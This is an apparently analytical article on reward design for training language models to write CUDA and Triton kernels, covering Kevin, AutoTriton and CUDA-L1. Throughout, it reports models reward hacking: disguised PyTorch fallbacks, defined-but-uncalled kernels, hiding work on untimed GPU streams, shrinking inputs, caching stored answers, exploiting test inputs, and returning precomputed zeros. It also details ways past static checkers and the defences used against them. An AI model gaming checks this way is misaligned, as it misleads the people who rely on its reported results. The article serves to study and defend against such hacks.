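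Unlike the original KernelBench prompt, Kevin's required the model to replace the PyTorch operators with CUDA and prohibited `torch.nn` except for parameters, containers and initialization. The team enforced this with stricter checks that gave zero reward to any answer using a PyTorch functional operator. The ban also removed a legitimate way to make programs faster, since a developer who only wants speed would often leave a well-tuned convolution alone.

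### What the word searches miss

Searching for banned words is fast and doesn't require running the code. *KernelAudit* (2026), a study of the programs that validate generated kernels, concludes that output checks alone leave violations of the implementation rules unresolved, so some check of the code itself is needed. But PyTorch offers many ways to request the same computation, and a word search finds only those on its list.

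*Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025, on GitHub) turned Kevin's bans into a checker for KernelBench, which merged it in January 2026. The checker also had to ban names such as `torch.softmax`, `torch.tanh` and `torch.layer_norm`, which call PyTorch's own kernels but don't contain the string `torch.nn`. According to its description, the list is far from complete, and the checker doesn't replace checks while the program runs.

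A program can get around even the longer list in two other ways. It can reach PyTorch's internal operations from Python through `torch.ops.aten`, or it can call PyTorch functions such as `torch::matmul` from the C++ code that accompanies a CUDA kernel. Banning everything that starts with `torch::` isn't practical, because the example in Kevin's prompt uses `torch::zeros_like` to create its output buffer.

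*KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for Triton kernels, blocks `torch.ops.aten` by scanning each program's syntax tree. The scan also checks for code that constructs forbidden calls at runtime. Together with the benchmark's other safeguards, it intercepted 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. Scanning the syntax tree is more reliable than searching the text, but it still requires a list of what to block.

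A fallback can also be written without `try` and `except`. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* includes a program that uses an ordinary `if` to check whether its custom extension is missing and, if so, calls PyTorch's attention operation. The extension is always missing, so the custom kernel never runs. *TritonRL* (2025) similarly says that Kevin's and AutoTriton's syntax checks cannot detect subtler cases in which a program delegates the computation.

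*Fine-Tuning GPT-5* therefore uses two other checks. The first starts at the program's main class and follows every reference to another function or class. If this never leads to a custom kernel, the reward is zero. This catches a kernel that the program defines but never mentions again. It misses a kernel used only inside a branch that never runs, because the reference is still there. The second check uses another model to read the remaining programs and look for known hacks, with an extra category for unfamiliar ones. This can recognize a kernel that only copies data, but the reward now depends on that model's judgment.

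A program can also obey every ban and exploit the test inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, and all the test values were positive, so the result was correct, with a measured speedup of 374. Kevin's formula would give the program a score of 374.3. Among other changes, Zhang and colleagues added negative test values, which expose the trick.

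### Honest code that the bans punish

Taken literally, the ban on `torch.nn` would reject almost every valid answer, because a KernelBench answer is normally a class built on `torch.nn.Module`. The example in Kevin's prompt imports `torch.nn`, and the team's showcase kernel stores its weights in `torch.nn.Parameter`. The check the team ran must have been narrower than the paper's description. The KernelBench checker explicitly allows modules, parameters, containers and initialization, while blocking layers that compute something.

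The ban on `pass` has a similar problem. The reference program for one of Kevin's evaluation tasks contains the comment "Forward pass of the model." A plain text search for the word would reject an answer that kept this comment, or one that described its kernel as a two-pass algorithm. If the search also matches parts of words, the ban on `try` would reject answers containing "entry" or "geometry".

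Such mistakes affect training as well as scoring. If the only correct kernel in a group gets zero because of a comment, all 16 rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The model loses little if it learns to avoid a word in its comments, but it loses more when the ban covers useful code, such as a `try` block that tests several configurations and skips those the GPU can't run.

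One KernelBench reviewer recommended using a syntax tree, which solves the problem with comments by separating them from instructions. The reviewer also suggested replacing the forbidden PyTorch functions with versions that raise an error, so that any call to them would fail, however it was written. The merged version kept the text search, partly because it can scan large collections of existing kernels quickly. Users must turn the search on, and they can choose whether a pattern rejects a kernel or only produces a warning.

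The right rule on PyTorch use depends on the purpose. According to the checker's notes, mixing custom kernels with PyTorch is more practical for building fast systems, while requiring custom code for every operation may be more useful for testing or training a model. Another reviewer pointed out that avoiding PyTorch entirely might be too hard for the whole networks in Level 3.

### The output-memory bug

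Banning words could not stop kernels from exploiting the reference's output left in memory, because doing so required no forbidden calls. This bug helped kernels that did only part of the work as well as those that did none.

Suppose the correct output is eight numbers, and the generated program's uncleared buffer still holds the reference's copy of them. If the program's kernel writes only the first four, the other four are already correct and the program passes.

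The speed term made the reward for this especially high. A kernel that does half the work might take half the time. If the complete kernel had a speedup of 0.6, the incomplete one would have a speedup of about 1.2 and score about 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the complete kernel and 1.3 for a copy of the reference. A kernel that wrote no output could score far more, limited only by its launch time.

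Uncleared buffers are normal in fast code, because clearing a buffer wastes time if the kernel then overwrites every element. The team's own showcase kernel uses one, so prohibiting them would have been a poor solution.

Baronio and colleagues switched to running the generated kernel before the reference, so leftover memory can no longer contain the correct output for the current input. It might still hold the output from an earlier test, but that output should be wrong for new random inputs. This protection is weaker on tasks whose output hardly changes with the input, such as those METR removed from KernelBench, because an old output may still fall within the tolerance.

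The team also isolated each test so that a crash couldn't stop training, and enlarged very small inputs to reduce the effect of kernel start-up time.

### Results and the limits of the evidence

The main evaluation used 20 KernelBench tasks held out of training and 80 new ones. A language model wrote the new tasks by combining one computationally heavy operation with two to five others, and the researchers inspected them by hand. Each model produced 128 kernels per task, in 16 sequences of eight turns. The table counts a task as solved if any of these kernels was correct and uses the fastest correct one for the speedup.

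| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup | Faster than PyTorch | Speedup of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53 | 23% | 10% |
| Trained with one turn | 82% | 0.85 | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin, trained with four turns | 82% | 1.10 | 43% | 20% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | 21% | 13% |

Reinforcement learning raised correctness from 56% to 82% and the mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. The model trained with one turn showed the same gains in correctness and in the share of tasks faster than PyTorch. Multi-turn training added only speed, and the results at the 1.5 threshold suggest that much of the improvement came from kernels that were already fast.

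A few tasks can strongly affect this mean, which counts unsolved tasks as zero. Across 100 tasks, the difference between 0.85 and 1.10 adds 25 to the sum of the speedups. Three tasks improving from 1.0 to 9.61, the final speedup in the LayerNorm example, would account for all of it. The paper reports no median or geometric mean that would show how typical the gain was.

The results also depended on how the team used its 128 attempts. When each attempt started from scratch, Kevin solved 76% of tasks with a mean speedup of 0.65, while the model trained with one turn solved 73% with a speedup of 0.70. Multi-turn training therefore improved the model's use of feedback more than its first answers, as the summed reward encourages.

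Cognition's earlier blog post gave higher figures, with 89% of tasks solved and a speedup of 1.41. Those results covered the whole dataset, which included the 180 training tasks and only 20 that were new to the model. The paper's results on 100 unseen tasks are better evidence of how Kevin performs on new problems.

Newer general-purpose models have passed Kevin's level of correctness. In tests by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks with five independent attempts at each. Its average speedup was 1.43 by the standard method but only 0.88 when they used the wider range of test inputs and turned on TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA chips with little loss of accuracy. The averages and tasks differ from Kevin's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the drop shows how much a speedup can depend on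 the baseline.

The experiments behind Kevin's reward were also short. Each full training run took several days, and most stopped after 40 to 50 steps. In several runs the model began producing repetitive or nonsensical text around steps 35 to 40. An early sign was that it started its reasoning with phrases such as "Okay Amigos" instead of QwQ-32B's usual "Okay,". Limiting the size of each update and changing how the algorithm accounted for answer length delayed the nonsense until step 100.

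This instability makes the comparison of correctness weights harder to interpret. If the reward falls late in a short run, the cause may be a bad formula or a model that is starting to break down. Baronio and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from testing more exhaustively, including the number of turns. They also changed the starting model, the checks and the training method during the project, so we can't tell from the final results how much the 0.3 contributed.

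## AutoTriton: one point for correct Triton code, nothing for speed

In *AutoTriton*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, an open 8-billion-parameter model for programming, to write Triton kernels. They first fine-tuned it on 14,102 examples of Triton code with written reasoning, then ran GRPO on 6,302 tasks with a reward that ignored speed.

### The formula and the Triton rule

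$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the code passes the Triton rule and every test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula has two pass/fail checks and gives no partial credit, so a kernel that compiles but computes the wrong result scores 0. Because the formula has no speed term, a correct kernel scores 1 whether it takes a tenth of PyTorch's time or ten times as long.

The Triton rule is a linter, a script that inspects code without running it. The paper describes it as a check against Triton's language specification, but the only requirement the paper names is the decorator `@triton.jit`. Programmers put this line above a Python function to make Triton compile it into a GPU kernel. Code needs the decorator to define a Triton kernel, but it may never use the kernel it defines.

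The team wanted the rule because a program that only calls PyTorch passes the tests and would otherwise earn the full point. In its KernelBench prompt, the team asks for "custom Triton kernels" but, unlike the Kevin team, doesn't forbid PyTorch operations.

Because the reward leaves out speed, the scoring script doesn't have to time anything. This saves GPU time and prevents measurement errors or timer exploits from raising the reward.

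### What the rule changed

To test the rule, Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without it and counted the outputs that lacked `@triton.jit`. They ran the test on Level 1 of KernelBench and on TritonBench-T, a set of 166 tasks based on PyTorch functions.

| Model | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
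| After reinforcement learning without the rule | 18 | 25 |
| After reinforcement learning with the rule | 5 | 6 |

Reinforcement learning without the rule brought back much of the behaviour that supervised fine-tuning had removed. With the rule, the counts stayed close to their level before reinforcement learning but did not fall below it.

The way GRPO compares answers may explain why. Suppose that in a group of eight, two answers are correct Triton kernels, one only calls PyTorch, and five are Triton kernels with errors. Without the rule, the PyTorch answer counts as a success and gets an advantage of +1.29. With the rule, it gets −0.58, the same as the five faulty kernels, so training discourages it no more than a real Triton kernel with a small indexing error. If no answer in the group earns the point, training doesn't discourage the PyTorch answer at all.

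The counts only approximate successful cheating. Some outputs without the decorator would have earned nothing even without the rule. The original model produced 66 of them on TritonBench-T but passed the tests on only six tasks (3.6%). The counts also omit programs that include the decorator but do the work in PyTorch. When Liu and colleagues recorded which kernels ran, they found hacks in about 10% of the released model's Level 1 answers. Under a stricter checker in *TritonRL*, the model's Level 1 correctness fell from 87% to 57%.

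### A Triton ReLU and an uncalled kernel

Li and colleagues describe two ways in which the model still earned the point without writing the kernel they wanted. Suppose the task is a convolution followed by a ReLU. The model can write a Triton kernel for the ReLU and leave the convolution, which takes most of the time, to PyTorch:

```
@triton.jit
kernel relu(data):
    replace negative values in data with 0

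forward(x):
    y = PyTorch convolution of x
    run relu on y
    return y
```

It can also define a kernel and never call it:

```
@triton.jit
kernel conv_relu(data):
    do nothing

forward(x):
    y = PyTorch convolution of x
    return PyTorch ReLU of y
```

Both programs contain the decorator and return the correct output, so both meet the two conditions of the formula:

| Program | Contains `@triton.jit` | Correct output | Reward |
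|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch only | No | Yes | 0 |
| PyTorch, plus an uncalled Triton kernel | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| PyTorch convolution, Triton ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Triton for both operations, with an error | Yes | No | 0 |
| Triton for both operations, correct | Yes | Yes | 1 |

A program that would otherwise earn nothing can earn the point by adding a few lines that define a kernel it never calls. In the paper's example, the kernel's body is just the word `pass`. Kevin's ban on that word would have rejected this program, but not one whose uncalled kernel had a plausible body.

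Li and colleagues classify the ReLU kernel as low-quality rather than fake. It does real computation, and KernelBench's original rules allow it. They found low-quality implementations very common in all the models they tested.

AutoTriton may also have learned partial fusion from its supervised examples. The team made some of them by compiling PyTorch code with `torch.compile` and asking a language model to tidy up the result. PyTorch's compiler normally generates Triton code for simple operations such as ReLU but calls a tuned library for convolutions. The paper's example of partial fusion uses the variable names `in_out_ptr` and `XBLOCK`, which are typical of the compiler's output.

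The reward then favours the shortcuts, because the average reward for any style of answer is the chance that it passes. Suppose the model gets a full Triton convolution right 10% of the time and a Triton ReLU right 80% of the time, while a program with an uncalled kernel almost always passes. The average rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and nearly 1, so the model gets more reward for doing less of the work in Triton.

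In a group of eight answers, five might attempt the full convolution and one of them succeed, while two use Triton only for the ReLU and one includes a kernel it never calls. The successful convolution and the three shortcuts each earn 1, and the four failed attempts earn 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. These sum to −3 for the five convolution attempts and +3 for the three shortcuts, so training moves the model away from the convolution, the operation that most needs a good kernel.

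Later projects added checks for uncalled kernels. *DRTriton* (2026) still looks for the decorator but adds a no-op test like Predibase's. This test catches the uncalled kernel but not the ReLU shortcut.

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), a project for Huawei's AI chips, has a check that catches both. It traces calls from the program's main function, including through helper functions, and rejects the program if they never reach its kernel. The main function may call only its kernels and a short list of PyTorch functions that allocate or reshape data, so a program that calls a PyTorch convolution is rejected. This list is easier to keep complete than Kevin's list of forbidden functions.

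### A slow kernel earns as much as a fast one

Without a speed term, the reward gives the model no reason to speed up a kernel that already works. When every answer in a group is correct, none gets an advantage, even if one runs three times as fast as the rest. The model also gains nothing by replacing PyTorch's convolution, although convolution takes most of the run time.

The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning, as percentages of tasks. TritonBench-G contains 184 kernels from GitHub. It measures speed against the original Triton code, while the other benchmarks measure it against PyTorch.

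| Benchmark | Correct | Faster than the baseline | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench Level 1 | 29 → 36 | 10 → 10 | 4 → 6 |
| KernelBench Level 2 | 27 → 45 | 8 → 17 | 3 → 0 |
| KernelBench Level 3 | 6 → 20 | 2 → 10 | 2 → 4 |
| TritonBench-T | 34.9 → 39.2 | 15.1 → 17.0 | 7.8 → 6.0 |
| TritonBench-G | 14.1 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 7.6 | 1.1 → 2.2 |

Correctness rose on all five benchmarks. The largest gains were on Levels 2 and 3 of KernelBench, where a model can replace one operation that takes little compute and leave the rest unchanged. The tests check only the output, so some of the gains may come from partial fusions and uncalled kernels.

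Speed improved less clearly than correctness. On TritonBench-T, the share of correct kernels that beat PyTorch stayed at about 43% after reinforcement learning. It fell from 34% to 28% on Level 1 and rose from 30% to 38% on Level 2. These changes involve only a few tasks, but they are consistent with a reward that made correct answers more common without making them faster.

With ten attempts per task, AutoTriton's median speedup was 0.69 on Level 1, 1.01 on Level 2 and 1.00 on Level 3. Programs that leave most of the work to PyTorch would produce medians close to 1.0. The Level 2 and Level 3 medians are only weak evidence that AutoTriton's programs did this, since several other models also had medians of 1.00 on Level 3.

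In the same comparison, Kevin got 86% of Level 2 tasks correct and AutoTriton got 88%, but Kevin's median speedup was 1.24. Li and colleagues offer three possible reasons for Kevin's lead in speed: it writes CUDA, it has four times as many parameters, and its training included 180 of the test tasks. Kevin's reward also included speed, and its checks banned PyTorch operators, either of which could have contributed.

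### Training without supervised examples

Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the original model, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward rose noticeably during training, but most of the model's answers used the uncalled-kernel trick, so the rise was not good evidence that the model was learning to write Triton.

As with Kevin's smaller starting models, the likely cause is that the model had few legitimate successes to learn from. As a rough guide, the original model's success rate on TritonBench-T was 3.6%. If all training tasks were that hard, about 75% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. An answer with an uncalled kernel would be the only one rewarded in such a group, so training would reinforce it strongly. After supervised fine-tuning, the success rate was 35%, and at that rate only about 3% of groups would have no correct answer.

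Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have done more than the rule to prevent cheating. The rule didn't stop a model that couldn't yet write Triton from exploiting it, but it worked reasonably well for a model that could.

### Would a speed reward have helped?

Li and colleagues suggest that rewarding speed might counter the low-quality answers, but it could strengthen the incentive to write a kernel and never call it. Like the copies in Kevin's training, a program with an uncalled kernel runs at PyTorch's speed, which many genuine kernels don't reach. If the reward were 1 plus the speedup, that program would score about 2.0, while a genuine kernel with AutoTriton's median Level 1 speedup of 0.69 would score 1.69.

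The table shows the effect on a group of eight correct answers, with advantages divided by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Speedup | Advantage, AutoTriton's formula | Advantage, 1 + speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalled kernel (four answers) | 1.00 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Slow honest kernel (three answers) | 0.69 | 0 | −1.23 |
| Fast honest kernel (one answer) | 1.17 | 0 | +1.51 |

The speed term rewards fast, genuine kernels most, but it also makes the model more likely to write kernels it never calls and less likely to write slow, genuine ones. A model usually has to write slow kernels before it can write fast ones, so adding the term works best once the model can already beat PyTorch. Beating PyTorch is especially hard for convolutions. Liu and colleagues' model tried to write them in Triton, but it couldn't match cuDNN, NVIDIA's tuned library, and fused the other operations instead.

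A model trained with a speed reward can still learn to fuse only some of the operations. Liu and colleagues added the speedup to their reward and rejected programs that ran no Triton kernel. During training, the share of Level 2 answers that were faster than PyTorch rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. They found a similar gap in AutoTriton, which had no speed reward. Of its Level 2 answers, 30.6% were at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

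*TritonRL* compares correctness and speed rewards more directly, and checks kernels more strictly before rewarding them. When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its kernels beat PyTorch on 35% of Level 1 tasks and were twice as fast on 12%. When it was rewarded only for the speedup of correct kernels, they beat PyTorch on 33% and were twice as fast on 15%. These were single training runs, and Level 1 consists of single operations, so the results don't settle whether a speed reward would discourage partial fusion on longer tasks.

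Another option is to give a higher reward only to kernels that are clearly faster than PyTorch. *iCoder-27B* gives 0.5 for a correct kernel and 1.0 if its speedup exceeds 1.05, so a fallback that only matches PyTorch's speed doesn't get the higher reward. But if the checks miss the fallback, it still earns 0.5, more than the 0.2 given to a genuine kernel that compiles but produces a wrong answer.

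## CUDA-L1: the measured speedup as the whole reward

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from AutoTriton's, used the simplest speed reward: the program's speedup if it works, and zero if it fails. The team first fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 2,105 working programs that six existing models had written for KernelBench's 250 tasks, and then on the model's own working answers. The model could then produce working code for 247 of the tasks, so the team could use the reinforcement learning that followed mainly to improve speed. The team trained and tested on the same tasks, so the results are better evidence of how much the method can speed up programs for those tasks than of how it handles new ones.

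### The reward and the task

For a generated program d, the reward is

$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the program fails} \\ \operatorname{median}(b_1, \dots, b_7) & \text{if it works} \end{cases}$$

where each b is the average of many speedup measurements. A program works if it matches the reference on 1,000 random inputs, compared with KernelBench's five, and takes less than 1,000 times as long. In Kevin's terms the weight on correctness is zero. Kevin's reward levelled off with that weight, but Kevin began with a model that rarely wrote a correct kernel.

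The prompt requires a faster program with identical behavior but doesn't forbid PyTorch, so a copy of the reference legitimately scores 1.0, and partial fusion is acceptable. One of the team's showcase answers, for the diagonal-matrix task from the first section, contains no custom kernel. CUDA-L1 wrote `A.unsqueeze(1) * B`, which multiplies each row of B by the matching diagonal entry and runs 64 times as fast as the reference. It would have scored zero under AutoTriton's rule because it lacks `@triton.jit`.

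With PyTorch allowed, a model has little reason to disguise a fallback. It has a strong reason to make the measured time shorter.

### Thirty minutes of timing per program

The team found that the same program could give quite different times from one run to the next, which made training unstable. It measured each program in seven steps:

1. Give the evaluation a GPU of its own. Other jobs disturb the times even when they seem to use little of the chip.
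2. In every round, run both the reference and the generated program, in random order. The program that runs second often benefits from data already in the cache.
3. Repeat for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million rounds.
4. Split the measurements into seven buckets and average each one. Discard the evaluation if the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005.
5. Take the median of the seven averages.
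6. Cut the result to two decimals, rounding towards 1. A speedup of 1.118 becomes 1.11, and 0.992 becomes 1.00.
7. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, measure again on another GPU of the same type. Accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

The variance limit does more than the median to keep outliers from affecting the reward. If six buckets agree, the seventh can be off by only about 0.2 before the script discards the evaluation. An error of that size would move the mean by 0.03 and leave the median unchanged. The limit is also stricter for fast programs, because it doesn't scale with the speedup. If bucket averages typically vary by 2%, a program with a speedup of 1 passes easily, but one with a speedup above about 3.5 tends to fail.

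Under Kevin's reward, tiny timing differences among identical copies could turn into large advantages. Rounding towards 1 removes these differences. Measurements of 0.992 and 1.009 both become 1.00, so the model doesn't learn from the noise.

All this is expensive. Eight answers to one task take four GPU-hours to time.

The procedure removes random error, but it can't detect a program that distorts the timing in the same way every time. If a program takes 2 ms, as long as the reference, but makes the timer stop after 0.02 ms, it will show a speedup of 100 in either order, in all seven buckets and on the second GPU. The variance will be low and the script will accept the result. Longer timing can even raise a cheating program's measured speedup. If a program does the work once and then returns the stored answer 50 times as fast, its average speedup is about 45 over ten rounds and almost 50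 over ten thousand.

### Work on a stream that the timer didn't watch

The most damaging exploit made the measured runtime too short. A GPU can process several streams, or queues of tasks, at once. KernelBench recorded a start time on the main stream, ran the program, recorded an end time on the same stream, and only then waited for the whole GPU to finish.

CUDA-L1 learned to create extra streams and run the work there. The main stream had almost nothing to do, so it reached the end marker immediately, and the measured time left out the work on the other streams. The final wait still let those streams finish, so the output could be complete and correct when the script read it.

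Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%). The apparent speedup across all 250 averaged 18x. If the other 168 programs averaged 3.12x, the figure the team later reported for all tasks, the 82 exploits must have averaged about 48x.

The repaired timer makes the main stream wait for the others before it records the end time:

```
record the start time on the main stream
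run the generated program
for each extra stream that the program created:
    make the main stream wait for it
record the end time on the main stream
wait for the GPU to finish, then read both times
```

The repaired timer includes the program's hidden work in the measured time. Programs can still use extra streams, which have legitimate uses. If a program runs two independent 1 ms operations in parallel and finishes both in 1.2 ms, the timer records 1.2 ms.

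The repair works only if the timing code has a complete list of the streams. A program could still run untimed work on a stream missing from that list, perhaps one created inside compiled C++ code. Waiting for all GPU work to finish before recording the end time would require no list, but it would add a small delay that matters for very short kernels.

### Smaller problems and stored answers

CUDA-L1 also sometimes reduced settings in the KernelBench programs, such as the batch size and the input dimensions. The programs then looked much faster because they were solving a smaller problem. For example, halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth.

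The prompt tells the model to keep these settings unchanged. A stronger defence is to take every setting and input from the reference, so that the generated file cannot affect the size of the test.

In another exploit, the program stored each result under the memory address of its input. When a later input had the same address, the program returned the old result without computing anything. PyTorch reuses memory, so a new input with different contents can easily have the same address as an old one.

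The correctness test should catch stored results, and usually did, but some passed because the test accepts small differences. For example, the average of a million random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution is nearly always within 0.004 of zero, so a stored answer almost always passes a tolerance of 0.01. Running 1,000 tests instead of five makes little difference. The prompt also forbids caching, but it can't enforce that rule. Li and colleagues say that prompting alone wasn't enough to stop the stream exploit.

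### A second model as a checker

When a reward jumped sharply, the DeepReinforce team had DeepSeek-R1 check the program for cheating. DeepSeek-R1 caught over 60% of hacks. To help it, the team kept a database of known hacks and showed it the three most similar cases. The team's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that the database grew to more than 500 patterns and improved detection accuracy by 25%.

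When the reward has no upper limit, cheating can earn a higher average reward than honest optimization even if the checker catches 60% of exploits. Suppose an exploit shows a speedup of 20 and gets zero reward when caught. Its average reward is 8, four times that of an honest kernel with a speedup of 2. The checker would have to catch 90% of such exploits to make the averages equal.

The checker reads a program only after a large jump in reward, so it may miss an exploit that raises a speedup from 1.1 to 1.3. The database helps most with variations on earlier exploits. Both tools are still useful against the kind of exploit that inflated the early results, since a hidden stream usually produces a very large jump.

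### Clipping at 1.5 standard deviations

The last defence limits how much any one reward can influence training. Before GRPO compares the answers in a group, the team standardises each reward and clips it:

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r_{\text{smooth}} = \min\big(\max(z, -1.5),\ 1.5\big)$$

GRPO then normalises the clipped rewards within the group as usual. Whether the clipping achieves anything depends on where μ and σ come from.

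If the mean and standard deviation come from the same group, clipping doesn't limit an outlier's advantage. When one answer in a group of eight has a measured speedup of 50 and the other seven have 1.0, the outlier's z is 2.65, and clipping reduces it to 1.5. GRPO then normalises the rewards again, and because the group still has one high value and seven equal low ones, the outlier's advantage returns to 2.65. As with Kevin's lone successes, the size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage.

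DeepReinforce describes μ and σ as rolling statistics updated every 100 iterations, so they come from a wider pool of rewards. The following table shows the difference this makes for the first section's group of eight kernels, one of which was mistimed. The clean pool has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The contaminated pool is the same except that one reward in a hundred is a false 50.

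| Measured speedup | No clipping | μ and σ from the group | Clean pool | Contaminated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (four kernels) | −0.40 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −0.54 |
| 2.0 (three kernels) | −0.34 | −0.32 | +1.00 | −0.15 |
| 50 (one kernel) | +2.64 | +2.64 | +1.00 | +2.60 |

With the clean pool, clipping caps the rewarded speedup at 1.2 + 1.5 × 0.5, or 1.95. The genuine kernels reach the cap, so the false result no longer outranks them. It still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely.

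This protection is fragile. One false result in every hundred raises the pool's mean to 1.69 and its standard deviation to 4.88. That raises the cap to about 9 and gives the genuine kernels a negative advantage again. When a third of the programs hide their work from the timer, their inflated scores also raise the cap. Clipping therefore works best after other checks have removed most exploits.

Clipping also affects slow kernels. In the clean pool, the lower limit corresponds to a speedup of 0.45, so a correct kernel with a speedup of 0.4 gets the same reward as one that crashes, and training doesn't favor the correct one.

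The team's reason for choosing 1.5 doesn't fit the formula. Li and colleagues consider a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch already significant, and DeepReinforce calls it the "maximum reasonable speedup." But the formula applies the limit to standardised rewards, where 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the mean. That equals a 1.5× speedup only by coincidence, for example when the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A 1.5× limit on the speedup itself would have been simpler and would not have moved when exploits entered the pool, but it would have given the same reward to almost half of CUDA-L1's final programs, whose median speedup was 1.42.

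### High scores also enter the prompt

Besides using speedup as the reward, CUDA-L1 puts earlier programs and their speedups in the training prompt. The model has to explain why some are faster before it writes a new one. Li and colleagues call this contrastive reinforcement learning. They argue that a model learns more when it sees the scores than when they only adjust its parameters.

This gives an undetected exploit another way to spread. The team stores working programs in buckets by speedup and draws two different buckets for each prompt. The probability of drawing bucket i is

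$$P(B_i) = \frac{\exp\big((\bar s_i - \mu_s)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\bar s_j - \mu_s)/\tau\big)}$$

where s̄ᵢ is the bucket's average score, μₛ is the average over all buckets, and τ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Li and colleagues say that subtracting μₛ keeps large scores from dominating. It has no effect, because the same factor appears above and below the line and cancels. With buckets at 1, 2 and 20 and τ = 1, the bucket at 20 is almost certain to appear in the prompt. If its program cheats and the database keeps the unclipped score, the model will be asked to study the cheat and improve on it.

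The comparison with ordinary GRPO suggests that the prompts helped, but that most of the typical gain didn't depend on them.

| Training | Mean speedup | Median speedup | Tasks faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.36 | 1.09 | 165 |
| With ordinary GRPO | 2.41 | 1.33 | 221 |
| With randomly chosen examples in the prompt | 2.14 | 1.21 | 206 |
| With high-scoring examples in the prompt | 3.12 | 1.42 | 240 |

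Ordinary GRPO already raised the median speedup from 1.09 to 1.33. Adding examples to the prompt made the results worse when the team chose the examples at random, but better when it favoured fast kernels.

### From 17.7 to 3.12

*CUDA-L1* first reported an average speedup of 17.7× on NVIDIA's A100 and a maximum of 449×, and its Hugging Face page still shows the abstract with those figures. By the ninth version of the paper, the average was 3.12× and the maximum 120×. The averages for other GPUs fell similarly.

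| GPU | Mean, first abstract | Mean, revised | Median, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17.7 | 3.12 | 1.42 |
| H100 | 17.8 | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| RTX 3090 | 19.0 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| L40 | 16.5 | 3.13 | 1.31 |
| H20 | 13.9 | 2.38 | 1.34 |

Li and colleagues attribute an overall 18x speedup in their "initial implementation" to the stream exploit. This is almost certainly the 17.7x speedup in the first abstract, so the exploit affected the published results as well as the training runs. The team's reply to an outside tester on Hugging Face points to the same cause, listing a fix for time synchronisation along with new comparisons against stronger baselines.

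The tester had also objected that some programs contained no custom CUDA code, and that others gained speed by changing PyTorch settings or by using CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them with less work for the CPU. The tester argued that the baseline should use the same features. After correcting for these problems and the timing errors, the tester found speedups below 1.5 on all five tasks tried. Five tasks are too few to estimate the average, but the result is consistent with the revised median of 1.42.

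One of the team's examples supports the complaint about CUDA graphs. Its program for an LSTM, an older type of neural network, runs 3.4 times as fast as the reference but still uses PyTorch's LSTM. DeepReinforce reports that none of the program's other changes helped without CUDA graphs. The speedup is useful to someone who wants to run the network faster, but it is weak evidence that the model can write better kernels.

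The team added baselines that account for some of this. For the last row of this table, Claude 4 rewrote the references to use CUDA graphs, and 229 of the tasks gave usable results.

| Baseline on the A100 | Mean speedup | Median speedup | More than 1% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default PyTorch | 3.12 | 1.42 | 226 of 250 |
| `torch.compile` | 2.77 | 1.72 | 203 of 250 |
| `torch.compile`, reduced overhead | 2.88 | 1.67 | 200 of 250 |
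| PyTorch with CUDA graphs | 2.81 | 1.20 | 147 of 229 |

CUDA-L1's code was more than 1% faster than the CUDA graphs baseline on 64% of tasks, compared with 90% for the default PyTorch baseline. Its median speedup was also lower against CUDA graphs, at 1.20.

The means are less representative of a typical task because a few very large speedups raise them. Without its fastest program, the A100 average would fall from 3.12 to 2.65. On the H100, one program has a speedup of 368, and without it the average would fall from 3.85 to 2.39. The team's introductory comment on Hugging Face also gives 2.39 for the H100, so this one program may account for the whole difference between the two published figures. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 record of *CUDA-L1* gives medians beside the means, which is clearer.

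### A speedup of 120 from an answer that is always zero

The fastest program on the A100 skips all of the computation in its task. DeepReinforce describes the task as a transposed convolution followed by pooling and other steps, but the reference code printed below that description is for a different task, which applies a 3D convolution, normalises the result, takes a minimum, clamps the values to a range, and applies dropout (randomly setting some values to zero).

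The minimum and the clamp together turn every value into 0. With the task's lower limit of 0, the minimum step replaces every positive value with 0, and the clamp then replaces every negative value with 0. For example, −2, 0.7 and 3 become −2, 0 and 0, and then 0, 0 and 0. Dropout leaves zeros unchanged, so the output is the same for any ordinary input, whatever the convolution computes.

CUDA-L1's program checks whether the lower limit is 0. If so, it returns zeros it prepared in advance, which makes it 120 times as fast.

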